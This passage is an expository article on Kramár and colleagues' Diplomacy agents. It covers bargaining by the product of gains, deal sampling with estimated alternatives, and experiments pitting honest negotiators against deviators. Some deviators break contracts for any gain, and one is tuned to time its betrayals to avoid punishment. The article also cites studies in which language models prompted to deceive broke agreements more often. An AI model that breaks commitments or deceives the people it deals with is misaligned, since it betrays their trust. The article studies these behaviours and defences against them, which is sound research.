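Only the product rule meets all four conditions. In outline, the proof starts by rescaling each player's gains so that the deal with the largest product gives each of them exactly 1. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the players could toss a coin to choose between it and the deal at (1, 1), and with enough weight on (1, 1) their expected gains would have a product above the maximum of 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two players and has one edge along the line where the gains add up to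 2. If every point in that square were available, (1, 1) would be the only choice that met the first two conditions. Removing the unavailable points does not change the choice, by the last condition.

The condition about units is useful in Diplomacy because one partner may be far stronger than the other. If France has a 40% chance of winning and England 5%, a rule that added their gains would mostly favor France, whose chances tend to change by larger amounts. A rule that multiplies their gains avoids this, because making all of France's gains ten times larger makes every product ten times larger and does not change the ranking of deals.

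Nash's proof assumes that players can agree to choose between deals at random, which the Diplomacy agents cannot do. If France and England could agree to choose Deal A a quarter of the time and Deal B otherwise, their expected gains would be 0.0375 and 0.025. The product is about 0.00094, slightly higher than for Deal B alone. Because the agents can only compare a finite list of deals, the product is still a sensible way to score them, but Nash's proof that it is the only acceptable rule does not apply.

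Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. The Baseline Negotiators come close to this because they all use the same policy and value function. France estimates what a deal is worth to England with the same networks England uses, so their estimates differ only because each agent draws its own samples. France's estimate could be much further off if England were played by a human or by an agent trained differently.

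### Finding deals worth offering

The algorithm for Propose-Choose is Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling (MBDS). Its main difficulty is the number of possible deals, because any legal move for one player can be combined with any legal move for another to make a contract. MBDS therefore evaluates only a small sample of promising combinations.

To prepare an offer from France to England, it draws many candidate moves for each of them from the policy. It then scores each candidate and keeps the best few on each side. For a French candidate *c*, the score is

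(France's value if it plays *c*) + β × (*q*_F / *q*_E) × (England's value if France plays *c*).

Here *q*_F and *q*_E are the two players' estimated chances without a deal, and β, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much weight England's interests get. If β were zero, France would keep only the moves best for itself and would rarely have anything attractive to offer. The ratio puts the two players on the same scale. If France's chance is 0.30 and England's is 0.10, a change of 0.01 in England's chance counts as 0.03 before the weighting by β.

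MBDS then combines every remaining French move with every remaining English one. Ten of each would give a hundred possible contracts. For each contract, it fixes the French and English moves, draws the other five players' moves from their ordinary policies, and averages the value function's estimates for France and for England. It uses these two averages, like the numbers for Deals A and B, to calculate the product of the gains.

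This shortcut may miss good deals. MBDS first scores each French candidate by itself, using moves that England would be likely to make anyway. An order to support an unusual English attack scores poorly this way, so MBDS may discard it before evaluating it together with the attack that would make it worthwhile.

### What each side could get elsewhere

The product also requires a no-deal value for each player. For a simple first estimate, MBDS assumes that France and England each play the move that looks best for its own side, draws the other players' moves as before, and averages the resulting values.

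This estimate is often too low, because a player that turns down England can still make a deal with Italy. Negotiators call this fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". France's best alternative to a deal with England depends on what Italy would accept, which depends on what Italy could get from Austria-Hungary, and so on for the other players.

MBDS handles this by simulating the negotiations in rounds. In each round, it finds the highest-scoring deal for every pair of players, given their current alternatives. It then updates each player's alternative to dealing with each partner, using the best deal that player could expect from anyone else. The next round scores deals using these new alternatives.

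Kramár and colleagues liken this to the model of trade in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2010), in which each trader can make a deal with only one neighbour and the two must agree how to split the profit. In one example, trader *c* can earn 2 dollars with *a* or 1 dollar with *d*, and neither *a* nor *d* has anyone else to trade with. At first everybody offers an even split, so *a* offers *c* 1 dollar and *d* offers 50 cents. Because *c* could get 50 cents from *d*, *a* raises its offer to 1.25. To compete, *d* offers *c* the whole dollar, and *a* then raises its offer to 1.50, where it stays. That leaves 50 cents for *a* and nothing for *d*, although *d*'s offers raised *c*'s share from 1 dollar to 1.50.

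If everybody updates at once, the estimates can swing back and forth for ever. The remedy is to move only part of the way towards each new estimate:

new alternative = (1 − κ) × old alternative + κ × best offer from anybody else.

MBDS also uses a damping factor, κ, to stop the simulated players from switching partners back and forth. The factor is above 0 and at most 1, and smaller values make the estimates change more slowly.

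The update can change which deal France offers England. Suppose France finds that a deal with Italy would give it a 0.18 chance of winning. With κ at one half, the value of France's alternative to a deal with England rises from 0.14 to 0.16. France's gain from Deal A falls to 0.04 and its gain from Deal B to 0.01, while England's gains stay the same. The products of the two players' gains become 0.0004 for Deal A and 0.0003 for Deal B, so MBDS now selects Deal A, which is better for France.

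Bayati and colleagues proved that their process settles quickly on a balanced set of trades if one exists, but some markets have none. For example, if any two of three traders can split a dollar, the third can always tempt one of them away by accepting a smaller share. The proof also assumes that traders can divide the profit however they like. Diplomacy players cannot transfer part of their chance of winning to each other and have to pick from a list of joint moves, so the proof does not cover MBDS, and its simulated rounds are only a practical way to improve the estimates.

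After the last round, the agent offers each possible partner the deal with the highest score. Once the offers are made, it scores them using the same alternatives. Among the partners with whom a deal has a positive score, it chooses the one whose highest-scoring deal is best for itself. If no deal has a positive score, it picks the deal it likes best among those that are still better for it than its alternative.

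### No haggling

Neither protocol lets an agent argue, threaten, bluff about its alternatives or wait until the last moment to pressure a partner. Such tactics can matter when agents negotiate in ordinary language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports on language models that bargained over points in a board game. On boards where both players depended on each other, models that applied deadline pressure gained an average of 1.3 points more than they gave up, but on asymmetric boards the tactic usually coincided with a net loss.

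The Diplomacy agents can also readily measure how good a deal is, because the value function scores every outcome. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) points out that contracts written in ordinary language have no obvious measure of mutual benefit. In one of its test environments, only three of nine pairings of language models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator outperformed the models. A program with fixed rules and a way to score deals can therefore be hard to beat, at least in a narrow setting.

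Kramár and colleagues see the separation of playing from negotiating as a limitation, and suggest that agents might become stronger if they learned the two together. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) moved toward this in other games. Its agents can voluntarily commit to future plans, and they learn how to do so from rewards.

### Negotiators against silent agents

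To test whether contracts help, Kramár and colleagues set up games with one to six Baseline Negotiators and filled the remaining places with silent agents, which chose their moves using the same policy and search. They played 10,000 games for each number of negotiators.

The negotiators' advantage grew with their number. At its highest, they won 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and 1.56 times as often, or 56% more, under Mutual Proposal. These peaks belong to games with six negotiators and one silent agent. If every game has exactly one winner, the ratios imply the following win rates:

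| | Each of six negotiators | The silent agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal strength** | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| **Mutual Proposal** | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| **Propose-Choose** | 15.6% | 6.3% |

The silent agent's 6.3% is about 630 wins in 10,000 games, where an equal share would be about 1,430. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But the negotiators win only slightly more than an equal share, so the ratio of 2.49 comes mostly from the silent agent's losses, much as successful pairs in Gifting gained at the third player's expense.

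The silent player would still have a strong reason to start negotiating, because doing so would more than double its win rate. All seven players would then be alike, each again winning about 14.3% of games, and the other six would lose their small advantage. Contracts cannot raise every player's chances of winning, and they are valuable to a player largely because its rivals have them too.

### Why the advantage grows

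Kramár and colleagues attribute the negotiators' growing advantage to having more potential partners. A lone negotiator has nobody to deal with, so it plays as a silent agent would and its expected ratio is one. Two negotiators can deal only with each other, and they may be England and Turkey, which are at opposite ends of the map and have little to offer each other for many turns. Six negotiators form fifteen possible pairs, so each negotiator is likely to have a neighbour worth dealing with.

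Peace contracts also redirect attacks. A negotiator at peace with most of its neighbours can take centres only from the rest. If six of the seven players can make peace contracts, they are always allowed to attack the seventh. The seventh also has to guard every border, while its rivals can leave some of theirs lightly defended.

Part of the growth occurs because more negotiators are taking wins from fewer silent agents, so the ratio can climb steeply even when no negotiator gains more from its contracts than before. If each negotiator's win rate rose by one percentage point however many negotiators there were, then with two of them, the five silent agents would lose 0.4 points each, and the ratio would be about 1.10. With six, the only silent agent would lose six points, and the ratio would be about 1.84.

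### Why exact deals did better than peace

Propose-Choose probably did better because its contracts specify exact moves, so they can commit a partner's unit to support a particular attack. A peace agreement only stops two players from attacking each other, so France, for example, still has to guess whether England will support its army.

The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the protocols differ in other ways too. A player can have six contracts at once under Mutual Proposal but only one under Propose-Choose, and the agents use a different algorithm for each protocol. Under Propose-Choose, the researchers had the negotiators ignore silent players, so that they would not waste their single choice on a player who could not agree. Kramár and colleagues add that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than peace.

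## What happened when agents could break their deals

Baseline Negotiators keep their contracts only because their programs rule out the forbidden moves. Kramár and colleagues then removed this restriction from some agents, which they call deviators. They tested two kinds, the Simple Deviator and the Conditional Deviator.

Both kinds of deviator negotiate exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does, with the same algorithms, policy and value function. They differ only when they later choose a move, so a partner cannot recognise them by their offers.

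Deviators also negotiate as if both sides will keep every deal. A deviator proposes peace with Germany, for example, only if a peace that both sides keep looks better than having no contract. It therefore passes up deals that would hurt it if it kept them, even when it could gain by signing and then breaking them. An agent that planned breaches while negotiating could probably win more often than these agents did.

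### The Simple Deviator

A Simple Deviator makes contracts and then runs the ordinary SBR search as if it had made none, which Bachrach and Kramár describe as "forgetting" the deal. It considers moves that the contract forbids, and it does not count on its partner to comply.

A Simple Deviator can still keep a peace contract by accident, whenever its highest-rated move doesn't attack its partner. Accidental compliance should be much rarer under Propose-Choose, where the contract specifies an order for every unit and a single different order is a breach.

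The earlier example of an invented peace between France and Germany shows how an agent can gain without planning to. The last column of the table below adds the case where Germany keeps the peace and France makes the moves it would have made anyway.

| What happens in the sample | France's value without peace | Both keep the peace | Only Germany keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither attacks the other** | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
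| **Germany attacks France** | 0.090 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| **France attacks Germany** | 0.170 | 0.140 | 0.170 |
| **Average** | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.153 |

France benefits from peace even if it keeps its word. If it breaks its word, it still avoids the German attack in the second sample and also makes its own attack in the third.

### The Conditional Deviator

A Conditional Deviator remembers the contract and uses it to predict its partner's move. When it has no deal, it chooses its move as a Baseline Negotiator would. When it has one, it goes through these steps:

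1. Draw a number of sets of orders for the other six players. For any player with whom it has a contract, draw only moves that the contract allows.
2. Draw candidate moves for itself from its ordinary policy, which takes no account of the contract, and find the one with the highest average value against those sets of orders.
3. Draw a second group of candidates that respect all of its contracts, and find the best of these against the same sets of orders.
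4. Play the first move if its estimated value is higher, and otherwise play the second.

In symbols, let *c*\* be the best move from the unrestricted group and *c*′\* the best from the permitted group. The agent plays *c*\* if

φ = *Q*(*c*\*) − *Q*(*c*′\*)

is greater than zero, where *Q* is the average estimated value. Sometimes *c*\* is itself a permitted move, and playing it breaks nothing.

Suppose England and France have agreed that the French army in Paris will move to Burgundy with support from the English army in Picardy. England is a Conditional Deviator. It draws two sets of orders for the other players, and the French army heads for Burgundy in both, as the contract requires. Germany attacks Burgundy in one and stays in Munich in the other. With invented values, and leaving all other units aside, England's comparison looks like this:

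| Order for the army in Picardy | Germany attacks Burgundy | Germany stays in Munich | England's average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support France, as agreed** | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| **Move to Belgium** | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| **Move to Paris** | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

If Germany attacks Burgundy and England withholds its support, the French and German armies bounce, so the French army stays in Paris and blocks the English one. If Germany stays in Munich, the French army leaves and England takes Paris. Moving to Paris averages 0.22 and keeping the deal averages 0.19, so England breaks the deal.

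A gain of 0.001 would have led to the same choice, because the comparison includes no penalty for breaking a promise. The agent estimates the values from a limited number of samples, so some breaches will bring no real gain. Under Propose-Choose, it compares the one permitted move with the best of many others, and sampling error may have made that move look better than it is.

If the agent is at peace with several players under Mutual Proposal, it makes a single comparison that covers all its contracts, and the move it chooses may break one peace and keep the others.

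### Where the gain comes from

The French army leaves Paris because of the contract. Without one, France might well have kept it there. If the army left Paris in only one in ten samples from France's ordinary policy, moving to Paris would be worth about 0.17 to England on average, less than the 0.18 it could get by moving to Belgium.

A Simple Deviator playing England would therefore go to Belgium, because it draws France's orders from the ordinary policy. It would break the contract, leave France without support and miss the chance to take Paris. Keeping the contract was worth 0.19, and breaking it this way would be worth slightly less.

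When a player breaks a deal, it benefits from a partner that has given up some of its attacks and may have left a border undefended, because Baseline Negotiators do not prepare for moves that the contract forbids. Simple Deviators benefit from both only by luck, while Conditional Deviators can also plan around what the partner will do. Comparing the two therefore shows how much an agent gains by using the contract to predict its partner's moves, beyond what it gains from being free to make any move.

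Partners can predict a Baseline Negotiator's moves especially well under Propose-Choose. Once it has agreed to an exact move, it plays that move without further search, so its partner knows every order it will give. Under a peace contract, the partner only knows which moves to rule out. Even rough predictions are valuable in Diplomacy. In work by Anthony and colleagues, the strongest exploiters of the silent agents won 48% of their games using their opponents' policy and value function, without knowing what any opponent would do on a given turn.

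Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, propose three measures that separate the deceiver's gain from the victim's loss. They apply them to proposals between human players, using the value function of Cicero, a Diplomacy program that negotiates in ordinary language. The names come from the vocabulary of scams. In the Paris example, with some further invented values for France, the measures work as follows:

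| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Bait** | The victim's value if it follows the proposal or its own plan, assuming the proposer keeps its word | France: 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02 |
| **Switch** | The victim's value, having followed the proposal, if the proposer keeps its word or breaks it | France: 0.17 − 0.13 = 0.04 |
| **Edge** | The deceiver's value, having broken its word, if the victim follows the proposal or its own plan | England: 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05 |

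The edge differs from the 0.03 that a Conditional Deviator calculates. That figure compares breaking the deal with keeping it, assuming France complies. The edge measures how much France's compliance helps England if England moves to Paris. In this example, England would not benefit from moving to Paris if there were no contract.

In a seven-player game, someone other than the deceiver may gain what the victim loses. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a case in which Italy falsely promised France that it would send an army to Munich. France believed the promise and lost Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany.

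The measures also help identify real lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a classifier on the three values and the text of each message, then tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which were lies. When it flagged a message as a lie, it was right 95% of the time, but it caught only about a quarter of the lies. Baseline Negotiators make no such check. They calculate a deal's value assuming both sides keep it, and so leave out what they would lose if the other side broke it.

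### Deviators against Baseline Negotiators

Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six deviators of a single kind, filling the remaining places with Baseline Negotiators. They ran 10,000 games in each setting and made the comparison under both protocols. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators. Conditional Deviators did far better, winning two to three times as often.

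The same ratio implies very different win rates depending on how many deviators are playing. If every game has exactly one winner, ratios of two and three work out as follows:

| Deviators in the game | Each deviator, ratio of two | Each negotiator, ratio of two | Each deviator, ratio of three | Each negotiator, ratio of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 25.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| **Three** | 20.0% | 10.0% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
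| **Six** | 15.4% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |

A lone deviator has six honest players to exploit, and at these ratios it would win far more than an equal share of 14.3%. If there were six deviators, each would win only slightly more than an equal share. The ratio would be high mostly because the one honest player would win so little, as happened to the lone silent agent among six negotiators.

Like the agents it exploits, a Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the deal. This is often wrong when the partner is also a Conditional Deviator. If France had been one too, its army might have stayed in Paris and blocked the English attack.

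When the ratio is above one, deviators win more than an equal share and negotiators win less. A negotiator could therefore raise its win rate by becoming a deviator, no matter how many others had already done so. Hughes and colleagues had pointed out the same incentive in Gifting.

The situation differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one respect, though. If Susan and Roberto both break their promises, both end up worse off, but if all seven Diplomacy players break theirs, each still wins one game in seven on average, the same as if all were honest.

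### What the victims could not do

Baseline Negotiators do not respond to broken contracts. Like the silent agents, they can react to an attack they have just suffered, but their negotiation algorithms keep no record of who broke a deal. If England takes Paris in the spring and a new contract with England looks good in the fall, France will sign it and again assume that England will comply.

This resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Roberto keeps his promise every round, whatever Susan does. Susan breaks hers each time and gets 8, while Roberto gets 5. Conditional Deviators look only one turn ahead and ignore how a breach affects later negotiations. This would normally be a serious flaw, but it does them no harm here because these opponents are just as willing to trust them after a breach.

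The victims of broken deals could not learn from experience, because the researchers kept the policy and value networks fixed throughout. The researchers also wrote the rule for breaking deals, so the results show that breaking them benefited the deviator, but not that the agents had learned to do it. Because all the agents used the same networks, a deviator could predict its partners better than it could have predicted unfamiliar players.

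Some evidence suggests that dishonesty can help an agent win even when the other players can respond. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models play a four-player conquest game with private negotiations and non-binding deals. When prompted to deceive others where necessary, an agent kept 62.2% of its agreements, down from 70.6%, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. It also sent a deceptive message in 83.0% of its negotiations, up from 21.1%, so broken agreements may account for only part of the higher win rate.

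## Shunning and punishing the players who break deals

Conditional Deviators do well partly because their victims go on trusting them. Kramár and colleagues next built two kinds of "defensive agents" that respond to a broken contract. Binary Negotiators refuse any further contract with a player who has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents also try to lower that player's chance of winning.

Both kinds of defensive agent start out as Baseline Negotiators, and neither ever breaks its own contracts. After the players reveal their orders, a defensive agent checks whether the contract allowed each partner's move. If it did not, the agent changes its behaviour towards that partner for the rest of the game. It responds the same way whether the partner gave a stray order in an empty province or captured a capital.

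Like a GRIM player, the defensive agents never forgive a defection, but each agent reacts only when a contract with it is broken. If England breaks a contract with France, only France reacts. Germany can also see England's orders, but it keeps signing contracts with England until England breaks one with Germany.

### Refusing further contracts

Bachrach and Kramár call shunning "a mild reaction". Under Mutual Proposal, a Binary Negotiator stops offering peace to the offender. Under Propose-Choose, it never again picks a contract that involves the offender. It still negotiates with everyone else and still chooses its moves to maximise its own chance of winning.

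Shunning removes the advantage a player gained by breaking a deal. In the earlier example, England could move into Paris because a contract required France to move its army to Burgundy. If France stops signing contracts with England, England has to guess where that army will go. England also loses the benefit of any deals with France that it would have kept.

A victim may lose very little by refusing to deal. In the same invented example, France's chance of winning was 0.17 if England kept the deal, 0.13 if England broke it and 0.15 if France followed its own plan. If England breaks such deals with probability *p*, signing one gives France a 0.17 − 0.04*p* chance of winning, which is more than 0.15 only when *p* is below one half. A Conditional Deviator breaks a deal whenever it expects even a slight gain, so France may well be better off not signing deals with one. But France would lose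 by shunning a partner who had broken one promise and would have kept most of the later ones.

The effect on the offender depends on how many players shun it. Suppose a single Conditional Deviator plays six Binary Negotiators and eventually breaks a contract with each of them. Nobody will then deal with it, so its position is much like that of the lone silent agent among six negotiators. That agent won about 9.7% of its games under Mutual Proposal and 6.3% under Propose-Choose. The deviator should do somewhat better, because it has already profited from its breaches.

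Shunning can backfire in a game with six Conditional Deviators and one Binary Negotiator. Once all six have broken a contract with the Binary Negotiator, it has no partners left. The deviators, which never shun other agents, continue to make contracts with one another.

### Paying to lower the offender's chances

A Sanctioning Agent changes its goal after a breach. Once player *j* has broken a contract with agent *i*, the agent looks for the move with the highest value of

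*V_i* − α × *V_j*,

where *V_i* and *V_j* are SBR's estimates of the agent's and the offender's chances of winning, and α, which is zero or more, sets how much the agent cares about lowering the offender's chance.

Suppose England has broken a contract with France, and France is now choosing between three moves. The values are invented.

| France's move | France's chance | England's chance | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 10 |
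|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Move A** | 0.18 | 0.20 | **0.18** | −0.02 | −1.82 |
| **Move B** | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | **0.06** | −0.84 |
| **Move C** | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.03 | **−0.75** |

When α is zero, France ignores England's chances and picks Move A, as a Baseline Negotiator would. When α is one, it picks Move B, which lowers its own chance of winning by 0.02 and England's by 0.10. When α is ten, it picks Move C, which leaves it with almost no chance of winning but lowers England's by another 0.02. As α grows without limit, the agent chooses moves only to minimize the offender's chance of winning.

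Kramár and colleagues set α to one, so a Sanctioning Agent will accept any loss to itself that is smaller than the loss it causes the offender. In this example, France would choose Move B at any α between 0.2 and 5.5.

The new goal also affects negotiation. Under Mutual Proposal, the agent uses the new score to decide whether to offer peace to other players. Under Propose-Choose, the score guides its choice among the contracts on offer, so it may prefer a deal with Italy that hurts England to one with Germany that would be slightly better for France. It still prepares its own offers as before. Kramár and colleagues also write that a defensive agent never reaches another agreement with a player who has broken one with it, so sanctioning includes shunning.

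France loses 0.02 by punishing England. In Gifting, injured players did not have to take a loss to punish anyone, because Hughes and colleagues had the software fine players who broke contracts.

### The results against Conditional Deviators

Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six Conditional Deviators and filled the remaining places with one kind of defensive agent. They tested both kinds under both protocols and compared the results with those for Baseline Negotiators. What they call the deviator advantage is the Deviators' win rate divided by the defensive agents' win rate, so a value below one means the defensive agents won more often.

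Shunning greatly reduced the deviators' advantage under both protocols. Depending on how many of each agent were playing, Binary Negotiators either won more often than the deviators or lost to them by a much smaller margin than Baseline Negotiators did. Deviators could still win more often when few Binary Negotiators were playing.

Sanctioning was a much stronger defence. Whenever Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators (at least four of the seven players), a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Against the same number of Baseline Negotiators, it would have won two or three times as often as its opponents.

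The Conditional Deviator is short-sighted, which did it no harm against Baseline Negotiators but now hurts it. It breaks contracts for tiny gains, often early in the game, so its victims have many turns left to punish it.

### Why numbers matter

One reason is that sanctions add up. A deviator that has betrayed six Sanctioning Agents faces six opponents that all choose moves partly to hurt it. Kramár and colleagues describe defensive agents as working as a group to repel deviators, although the agents do not plan this together and each responds to the breach of its own agreement. Under Propose-Choose, a deviator can have only one contract a turn, so it needs at least six turns to betray all six. Under Mutual Proposal, it can break several peace contracts at once.

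Numbers also determine who benefits from a punishment. The seven players' chances of winning add up to one, so when France switches from Move A to Move B, losing 0.02 and costing England 0.10, the other five players gain 0.12 between them. If England is the only deviator, all of that goes to players who keep their deals. If France is the only Sanctioning Agent and the other five are deviators too, all of it goes to deviators. Treating the invented chances as win rates gives:

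| | Deviators' average | Sanctioning Agents' average | Deviator advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One deviator, Move A** | 0.200 | 0.133 | 1.50 |
| **One deviator, Move B** | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.67 |
| **Six deviators, Move A** | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.76 |
| **Six deviators, Move B** | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.88 |

The same punishment moves the ratio in opposite directions depending on how many players deviate. It turns a lone deviator's large advantage into a disadvantage. When six players deviate, punishing England hurts England but leaves the deviators better off as a group, because France weakens its own position and helps England's other rivals.

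The table assumes that only England has broken a contract with France. When several players have done so, a Sanctioning Agent subtracts all of their chances from its own. Let *H* be the combined chance of the players who have not wronged France, and *V* France's own chance. The offenders' combined chance is then 1 − *V* − *H*, so with α at one, France's score for a move is

*V* − (1 − *V* − *H*) = 2*V* + *H* − 1.

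France therefore acts as if it cared about the players who have not betrayed it, giving their combined chance of winning half the weight of its own. If all six other players have betrayed it, *H* is zero and the score is 2*V* − 1, which ranks moves exactly as *V* does. France then plays only for its own chance of winning, because any chance one offender loses goes either to France or to another offender. A lone Sanctioning Agent can therefore end up punishing nobody when all the other players are deviators.

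Evolutionary models of punishment contain a similar threshold. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, studied a large population whose members meet in groups of *n*. Each contributor pays *c* into a pool, which is multiplied by *r* and shared equally among the whole group, including defectors who paid nothing. Punishers contribute, and also pay γ for every defector in their group to impose a fine of β on each. If punishers make up a share *z* of the population and everyone else defects, punishers do better than defectors when

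β(*n* − 1)*z* > *c*(1 − *r*/*n*) + γ(*n* − 1)(1 − *z*).

The left side is the total fine a defector can expect. The right side is what a punisher loses by contributing and by punishing. With the values in one of Sasaki and Uchida's illustrations (*n* = 5, *r* = 3, *c* = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.03), punishers do better than defectors once they exceed about a quarter of the population. Below that share, defectors do better because each punisher has many defectors to punish and each defector meets few punishers. The same reasoning applies to Diplomacy, though the figure of a quarter does not. When there are more punishers, each offender faces a heavier penalty and each punisher has fewer offenders to punish.

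In Sasaki and Uchida's model, by contrast, shunning defectors by excluding them from the shared pool works better than fining them. If exclusion is reliable and barely lowers the excluder's own payoff, it can spread even from a few excluders among defectors. The results probably differ because the model's defectors depend entirely on the pool, so an excluded defector gets nothing and the contributors divide its share. A shunned Diplomacy player keeps its armies and supply centres, and can still make contracts with anyone it has not yet betrayed.

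*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared ways to sustain trade among 18 language-model agents, including cutting links with defectors and paying to sanction them. A neutral mediator that carried out trades did best.

### What the defence costs among honest players

In these experiments, being ready to punish does not put an agent at a disadvantage if nobody breaks a contract. Among Baseline Negotiators, a defensive agent never has cause to change its behaviour, so it makes the same offers and moves as they do. It also keeps the full benefit of contracts when it plays against silent agents.

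Shunning and punishing both depend on agents not making mistakes. A Baseline Negotiator cannot break a contract by accident, and its partner can be certain whether it has complied. If agents sometimes misread a contract or gave the wrong order, one mistake between two honest players would end their cooperation for the rest of the game. Two Sanctioning Agents would fare worse than two Binary Negotiators, because the injured one would also start accepting worse chances for itself to reduce the other's. Contracts in ordinary language leave more room for such errors than a list of permitted moves.

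### What the sanctions restored

Biologists often define punishment by its effect on the offender. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, start from a definition in which a victim accepts a temporary loss to harm a cheat, the cheat then cooperates more, and the victim ends up better off. They argue that punishment can also serve a competitive purpose by lowering the cheat's payoff relative to the punisher's, even if the cheat never reforms. This works in many laboratory games because the punisher loses less than the target, just as France gives up 0.02 to take 0.10 from England.

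In Diplomacy, the sanctions restored the relative success of the players who keep their deals. Conditional Deviators follow a fixed rule for breaking contracts, which punishment cannot change. They may break fewer contracts against defensive agents, but only because those agents stop signing contracts with them. When Sanctioning Agents are in the majority, constantly breaking deals is no longer an advantage, so a player able to choose would have a reason to keep its deals. This result does not show whether a deviator that can adapt would become more honest.

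The researchers also built the punishment rule into the Sanctioning Agents instead of training them to discover that punishing is worthwhile, and the agents could not stop punishing when it hurt their own results. The experiment therefore shows that a group already committed to punishing can hold off persistent deal-breakers, but not that agents trained only to win would form such a group or keep punishing at their own expense.

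Later agents have had more choice about whether to punish. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained agents to adjust how likely they are to punish, which reduced costly and ineffective punishment while still promoting cooperation. The language models in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* responded to a partner's breach with one of their own in at least 89.5% of the relevant games, but they also broke many contracts with partners who had kept theirs.

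## A deviator tuned to choose its moment

The Conditional Deviator breaks a deal for any gain, so it provokes Sanctioning Agents early in the game and for little benefit. Kramár and colleagues then built the Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until breaking one looks both profitable enough and safe enough. They tuned it to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

### One breach per partner

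Defensive agents never forgive a breach, so a deviator can betray each partner only once per game and has to choose the best moment.

Suppose breaking a contract with France would raise England's chance of winning by 0.005 on turn 10 and by 0.06 on turn 80. If France is a Baseline Negotiator, England can break a contract both times. If France is a Sanctioning Agent, the first breach rules out the second and France also works against England for the next seventy turns, so England does better to pass up the small gain on turn 10.

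Waiting is also risky, because a better opportunity may never come. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which opportunities arrive one at a time and the player must take or refuse each without knowing what will follow. To solve it exactly, England would have to predict how much French retaliation would hurt it over the rest of the game. Kramár and colleagues used a simpler rule based on two quantities that the agent can calculate from its policy and value function.

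### The gain and the threat

The first quantity is the immediate gain from breaking the deal, which the Conditional Deviator also calculates. For a deviator *i*, it is

φ = *Q_i*(*c*\*) − *Q_i*(*c*′\*).

As before, *c*\* is the best move the deviator finds when it ignores its contracts, *c*′\* is the best move it finds that respects them, and *Q_i* is its estimate of its chance of winning. When England considered moving to Paris, φ was 0.03.

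The second quantity, ψ, measures the remaining strength of those who could retaliate. Kramár and colleagues use a player's chance of winning as a stand-in for its strength, because both depend on how many units it has and how well it has placed them. Let *j*\* be the contract partner with the best chance of winning after the deviator plays *c*\*. Then

ψ = min[*Q_j*\*(*c*\*), 1 − *Q_i*(*c*\*) − *Q_j*\*(*c*\*)].

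The first term is the strongest partner's chance of winning. The agent estimates this chance after the breach, so the estimate accounts for any centres or units the partner would lose. The second term is the combined chance of the other five players. ψ is the smaller of the two terms, so it is low if the partner is weak or is the only serious rival left.

Kramár and colleagues reason that betraying a partner who dominates the other players changes little, because that partner already has most of the incentive to hold the deviator back. The Sanctioning Agent's scoring rule has the same consequence. If England betrays France when the other five players have almost no chance of winning, nearly any chance of winning that England loses goes to France anyway, so the rule hardly changes which move France prefers.

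These invented positions show the three cases:

| Position after the breach | England | France, the strongest partner | Other five players | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early and even** | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| **Weak partner** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Two-player race** | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The formula also caps ψ at half the other players' combined chance of winning. If England has a 90% chance of winning, ψ is at most 0.05 whatever France's position. A player who is already close to winning therefore has a low ψ.

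ψ is a crude forecast of retaliation. It does not account for how many turns remain, and it includes only the strongest partner, although a single move under Mutual Proposal can break several peace contracts at once.

### Searching for two thresholds

The Learned Deviator has two thresholds, *t_φ* and *t_ψ*. It plays as a Baseline Negotiator until the first turn when φ is above *t_φ* and ψ is below *t_ψ*. From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator.

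This switch is permanent and applies to every partner. The agent may wait eighty turns for a good moment to betray France, then break a contract with Italy on the next turn for almost no gain. An agent that weighed each betrayal separately might do better, so the results are not an upper limit on what a patient deviator could gain.

The thresholds allow anything from constant deal-breaking to complete honesty. If *t_φ* is zero and *t_ψ* is above one half, the agent is a Conditional Deviator. If *t_φ* is so high that no gain reaches it, the agent is a Baseline Negotiator.

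Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds with a grid search. They tried combinations of several values for each threshold and compared how often the deviator won with how often a Sanctioning Agent did. For each combination, they played over 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. They also halved the number of sampled orders and candidate moves used in their earlier experiments, which saves computing time but makes the estimates of φ and ψ noisier.

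These were the results for the best thresholds under each protocol:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent** | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| **Average turn of a breach** | 82 | 93 |
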